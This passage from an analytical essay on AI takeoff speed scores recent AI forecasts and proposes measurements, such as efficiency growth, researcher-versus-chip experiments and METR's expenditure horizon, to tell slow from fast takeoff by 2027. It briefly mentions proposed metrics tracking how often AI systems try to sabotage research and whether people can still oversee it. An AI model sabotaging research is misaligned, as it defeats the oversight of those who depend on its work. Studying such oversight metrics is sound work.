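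The grade for the time-horizon prediction depends heavily on what counts as the forecast. Horizons at 80 percent reliability grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group published, which contained an error.

Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objected that the 65 percent came mainly from benchmark scores and data centres, and that uplift was only 17 percent of what the scenario predicted. A reply from the group's side pointed out that leading AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the speedup from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

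Uplift may have grown enormously in nine months, but the two grades also rest on different evidence. The first was low partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI helped in early 2025, and the second came from METR's assessment of one company. Uplift is the part of the scenario that matters most for takeoff speed, and its grade has changed far more than the grades for revenue or benchmarks.

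### Forecasts from judgement

In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting other events. Participants estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. For example, if it grew tenfold a year in those six years, it would have to grow a millionfold in two. The median estimate was 20 percent among the experts and 8 percent among the superforecasters.

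No one can score these forecasts yet, because the two-year period can begin as late as January 2027. The forecasts are about the average pace over the two years, so a takeoff that began late in 2028 might not count. If progress were twice as fast as in the earlier period for the first 18 months, it would have to be six times as fast for the last six months to qualify.

Even the final result will be weak evidence about which group forecasts better. If the threefold acceleration doesn't happen, the superforecasters will have given the correct outcome a 92 percent chance and the experts 80 percent, which favours the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.15. If it does happen, the experts will have given it a 20 percent chance and the superforecasters 8 percent, which favours the experts by a factor of 2.5.

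The two groups disagreed less about how likely the threefold acceleration would be if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. Their median estimates were 20.5 and 18 percent. They disagreed much more about the consequences for society. The experts' median estimates for all four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year, were above 18 percent, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5 percent. METR warns that the sample was small and that some answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

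Larger surveys have problems too. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for AI that outperforms people at every task was 2047, but the median for full automation of all occupations was 2116. AI that could do every task better than people could presumably do every occupation, so the answers depended heavily on the wording. Forecasts for the year ahead were easier to check. In a 2025 survey, respondents expected a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81 percent. The leading AI companies' combined revenue was about twice what they expected.

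In January 2026, Cotra made ten less technical predictions for the end of the year, giving five of them about an 80 percent chance and the other five about 20 percent. Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra's blog, reports that by 13 August two of the five more likely predictions had clearly come true: AI had completed a Pokémon game without special help and solved the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A third, that AI would make a simple story game, had probably come true. Of the five less likely predictions, only one had arguably come true, that AI would write a publishable mathematics or computer science paper. AI was still far from organising a wedding, another of the five.

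Cotra concludes that milestones are arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than predicted. But if the probabilities were right, about five of the ten milestones should be reached by December, and three or four in seven and a half months is not far from that pace. AI progress was much faster than Cotra expected in mathematics, but not in event planning. Cotra also notes that the tasks were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI.

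### A short and narrow record

These forecasts provide fewer independent tests than their number suggests. Cotra's time-horizon forecast, the AI Futures Project's April revision and the prediction of a slowdown all concern the same trend over the same months, so a single change in how companies trained their models could make all three too low. The errors have also changed direction. Several forecasts were too high in 2025 and too low in 2026, so correcting for the 2025 errors would have made some of the 2026 forecasts worse.

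No forecast has yet been tested in a period when AI does most AI research. The studies of San Francisco commuters and Mexican schoolchildren compared predictions with behaviour after a new option arrived. The AI forecasts that can be scored so far, however, cover months in which humans still chose most of the research problems. A trend that predicts those months well could fail once AI chooses the problems, and a structural model could predict the same months well even if it models the feedback incorrectly.

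The new forecasts for 2027 could provide a more relevant test, but they assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, and Anthropic has already delayed training its next model. If AI still doesn't match the best human researchers at the end of 2027, forecasters will have to estimate how much of the shortfall came from such delays before they can say whether the forecasting model was wrong.

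## Which measurements would tell a slow takeoff from a fast one?

The forecasts for 2027 will take a year to score, but AI companies and researchers could collect better evidence sooner. In Tadepalli's model of research tasks, learning exactly how fast AI is becoming more efficient would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates on its own, while learning the exact growth rate of METR's time horizon, which gets far more attention, would remove almost none.

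The 45 percent is a share of variance. If an event has probability p, the variance of the yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), which is highest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Progress accelerates in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, so the variance starts close to that maximum. A measurement might have two equally likely results, one that raises the probability of acceleration to 80 percent and one that lowers it to 20 percent. Either result reduces the variance to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the measurement removes 36 percent of it. Tadepalli makes this calculation across all the values an input could take and averages the results. Progress accelerates in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

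The growth of research staff comes second, at 11 percent, and none of the other four inputs exceeds 2 percent. But this ranking depends on the model. The time horizon scores low partly because Tadepalli gives its growth rate a narrow range and because AI's range of tasks is rarely what prevents acceleration in the simulations. The scores also concern only whether progress accelerates, not how quickly. An input that the model leaves out, such as chips for experiments, can't appear in the ranking, however much it matters.

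### How fast is AI becoming more efficient?

Even if a perfect measurement of efficiency growth confirmed Tadepalli's central figure of 0.92 a year, the returns to research could still be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.4, because the growth of research staff is also uncertain.

Tadepalli's main source for efficiency is a study of how quickly the price of running freely downloadable models fell, at a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, the study found that efficiency rose 3.2-fold a year (interval 1.5 to 6.8). The study covers a small set of models between April 2024 and November 2025, whereas the staff figures start in late 2022.

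To measure training efficiency, Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how much computing power they used to train each model since 2024. This would take very little effort, since the companies already have the figures. The efficiency estimate could still be biased, because some algorithms help more in large training runs and because gains from better data can be mistaken for gains from better algorithms.

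Outsiders can track small models cheaply. Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), calculated that training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026, a fall of roughly 2.5-fold a year. Part of that fall comes from better and cheaper chips. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, used a public training competition and found a gain of only about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed. Dividing these two rates by Tadepalli's figure for staff growth gives returns to research of 1.07 and 0.55, respectively. We can't learn much about the largest models from either estimate.

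### Changing researchers and chips separately

Ho and Whitfill guess that computing power makes up about two thirds of leading labs' research spending. If research effort responds to each input in proportion to its share, returns to research with a fixed number of chips are a third of the historical figure. Their estimate of 1.89 for language models then falls to 0.63. It would stay above one only if computing's share were below about 47 percent, so computing power, which Tadepalli's model omits, could by itself determine whether takeoff is slow or fast.

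One proposed experiment would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much each group improves its algorithms. If it also varied the number of researchers, it could estimate σ, which measures how well researchers and chips replace each other, but the changes would have to be large. The table shows how much research effort rises if researchers account for a third of it and the number of chips stays the same.

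| σ between researchers and chips | Twice the researchers | Ten times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.20 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 | 1.26 times | 2.2 times |
| 2.58 | 1.30 times | 3.2 times |

Similar teams often get very different results. If the typical difference is about 50 percent, an experiment that doubled the number of researchers would need roughly 300 teams in each group to distinguish the top row from the bottom row. If the experiment multiplied the number of researchers by ten instead, about a dozen teams in each group would be enough to distinguish even the first two rows.

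Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour as a cheaper substitute for staff in this kind of experiment, since no lab will give a dozen teams ten times the staff but it could give them ten times as many AI agents. However, agents may run out of easy improvements sooner than people do, which would look like a shortage of chips. The cheapest method Cunningham and colleagues suggest is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. By the arithmetic above, the answers would have to be accurate to within a few percent to estimate σ, though rougher answers could still show which input matters more.

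Someone has to pay for a training run of the largest size to find out whether a new algorithm works at that scale, as Ho and Whitfill acknowledge. Labs could at least test how often improvements found in small runs carry over to somewhat larger ones. If they usually do, a shortage of chips should hold research back less.

### Changing the AI model

Most trials compare people who have AI with people who don't. To estimate the strength of the feedback loop, researchers need to know how much a slightly better model adds, so Cunningham and colleagues ask for a randomised trial of extra capability. METR's pilot with two Claude models was a small trial of this kind.

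A company could run a larger experiment whenever it has a new model, by giving the model to a random half of its research teams two weeks early. If the model makes research 5 percent faster, the company would lose about a third of a day of progress by delaying access for the other half. As in METR's pilot, people would have little reason to drop out.

The effect needed for a self-sustaining acceleration is large enough that even a noisy trial might rule it out. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has to raise research effort by about 15 percent. If staff account for a third of research effort and chips are fixed, a model one point better would have to make staff almost 60 percent more productive. But two weeks may be too short for people to learn what a new model can do. Teams also share code, so the teams without the model would benefit from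 it too. The trial would also miss any gain from agents working alone.

### What companies could report

Growth in research effort is the average growth of staff, chips for experiments and computing power for running AI, weighted by what the company spends on each. Nobody outside the labs knows what share of spending goes to running AI. In a hypothetical example, staff and chips for experiments triple each year, and the computing power for running coding agents grows 100-fold in six months, similar to the rise in its share at OpenAI. If running these agents accounts for 1 percent of research spending, total research effort grows 1.8-fold in those six months. If it accounts for 10 percent, effort grows 2.6-fold. If efficiency also triples each year, the implied returns to research are about 0.93 with the 1 percent share and 0.58 with the 10 percent share. The second figure may be too low,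 because efficiency takes time to respond to a sudden burst of effort.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for companies, governments and outside researchers to track. Several are mainly about whether people can still oversee the research, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage it. These are the ones most relevant to takeoff speed, with the researchers' ratings:

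| Metric | What it would help estimate | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed for a fixed score | Growth of efficiency | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| People, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | What AI adds to research | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| How researchers spend their time | Which work AI has taken over | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Growth of research staff | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
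| Computing power by use | Share spent on running AI | Moderate to high | High |
| Computing's share of research spending | Weights of staff and chips | High | Moderate |

Each of these measurements can mislead on its own. Computing's share of spending rises when AI replaces staff, but also when chips get more expensive. Headcount might fall as AI takes over tasks, or rise because the remaining human work becomes more valuable. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the last human task could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics.

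### What the same money buys from AI and from people

METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) compares agents with people on one optimisation problem, the NanoGPT speedrun training competition mentioned earlier. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which both would achieve the same improvement. Agents would achieve more than people on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

To work out the cost of labor, METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate how much work each record took. The contributors remembered spending about 140 hours on six records that together cut training time by 9.8 percent. METR settled on about 16 hours for each 1 percent reduction, which at $150 an hour is the roughly $2,500 given earlier.

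METR then let six AI models work alone from a record set in March 2026, spending up to $10,000 per run over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no speedup that held up when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300, with Opus 4.8 the highest. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 percent faster, but the competition's maintainer would have accepted only about 60 percent of that gain. For comparison, METR values all the human work on the competition at about $250,000.

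The result depends heavily on the human cost, which METR acknowledges could be well off:

| Human cost of a 1 percent speedup | Horizon for Opus 4.8 | Speedup at that budget |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.1% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4% |

METR expects the speedup at the crossing point to be more stable than the dollar figure. That is true if people cost more than METR thinks, but not if they cost much less. The comparison also leaves out people working with agents. The starting record already included some improvements by AI, so less was left for the agents to find.

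The horizon exists only because agents' returns fall faster than people's. If agents kept up with people at every budget, the two curves would never cross. METR notes that if agents did this across most of AI research, it would count as automation by many definitions.

METR's data on people also bear on the returns to research. As contributors cut training time from three minutes to a minute and a half, each 1 percent speedup took about the same number of hours. In the standard equation, this implies that β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is near zero, which would make r very large. Evidence from research on fixed hardware is rare, but METR doubts the pattern would hold over a wider range. The hours come from contributors' memories and from an AI judge, whose estimates matched the contributors' only weakly. They also leave out the earlier research that contributors built on.

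### Why the data are scarce

Many leading companies stopped disclosing the computing power behind their models in 2024, though European law requires some disclosure. Sam McCandlish said of Anthropic's redactions that such details could help other labs go faster. Chan and colleagues expect companies to have further reasons for withholding information. A breakdown of computing power shows rivals how many chips a company has and how productive its research is. Data on how researchers spend their time can reveal strategy, and reports of AI sabotage could damage trust in a company's products.

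Companies may be selective about what they publish. Anthropic released previously unreported internal data in *When AI builds itself*, but it chose which figures to include. Its catalogue of research tasks would suit Tadepalli's model well because the tasks are weighted by staff time, but the company published only totals. Chan and colleagues add that a company might understate automation if it feared government intervention. They suggest that outside auditors check the figures, and that governments collect the most sensitive ones in confidence and publish industry totals. Those totals would protect companies poorly when there are so few of them. If only two reported, each could subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's.

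Small samples also make estimates imprecise, as Whitfill and Wu found with data from only four companies. Waiting for more years of data would improve the estimates only slowly, so experiments across many teams within one company look more promising.

New models also make measurements out of date. The expenditure horizons METR published on 21 July don't cover Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. Anthropic says Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends than Opus 4.8 did, which should lengthen its horizon. A lab could rerun the same test on each new model, as long as the developer hadn't trained the model on that problem.

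### Two predictions for 2027

The two predictions below show what we could learn from these measurements within a year. Both start from Anthropic's recent pace of about 29 points a year on its capabilities index. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training computation grows four- to fivefold a year, which would account for about 10 of those points. At 4.5 points per doubling, the remaining 19 or so imply that algorithmic efficiency is doubling about every three months.

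In the slow case, the pace falls by 7 percent with each doubling of efficiency, which corresponds to r = 0.8 and β = 0.5. In the fast case, it rises by 19 percent with each doubling, which corresponds to r = 1.5 and the same β. A thousandfold gain in efficiency would take about 43 months in the slow case and 14 months in the fast case.

| Measure | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings of efficiency, January to June | 1.9 | 2.5 |
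| Doublings of efficiency, July to December | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| Total gain on the index by the end of June | 13 points | 16 points |
| Total gain on the index by the end of December | 26 points | 40 points |
| Time horizon in December, starting from one working week | About 8 weeks | About 6 months |
| Extra research effort per index point | About 12% | About 23% |
| Agents against people on optimisation problems | People still better value for large gains | Agents better value at any budget on many problems |

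The time horizons assume that each doubling still goes with about 9 index points. The figures for research effort assume historical returns to research of about one. The last row is a judgement rather than a calculation. According to Globaia's summary of METR's assessment, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, so the fast case would require a big change in that ability.

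By June the predicted gains in the two cases differ by only 3 points. If the predictions are typically off by 3 points, a gain of 16 would raise the probability of a fast takeoff from 50 to 62 percent. By December the gap is 14 points, and even if the typical error had grown to 5, a gain of 40 would raise the probability from 50 to about 98 percent. The time horizons would also be far apart, but METR has few tasks long enough to measure either one.

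The 98 percent figure depends on these being the only two possibilities. Another invention like reasoning models could produce a 40-point year without a self-sustaining acceleration. A deliberate delay could also make a fast takeoff look slow, especially to anyone who sees only released models.

Researchers would therefore need to measure the index and the gain in research effort per point together, using the models inside the company. Cunningham and colleagues put that gain at about 9 percent so far, or nearer 3 percent after allowing for labour's share of research. If the index rose by 40 points while the gain stayed that low, a new training method would be a likelier explanation than feedback from AI, and the pace should eventually level off. A gain of more than 20 percent per point would be a warning sign of a fast takeoff, even if the index had risen by only 16 points so far.
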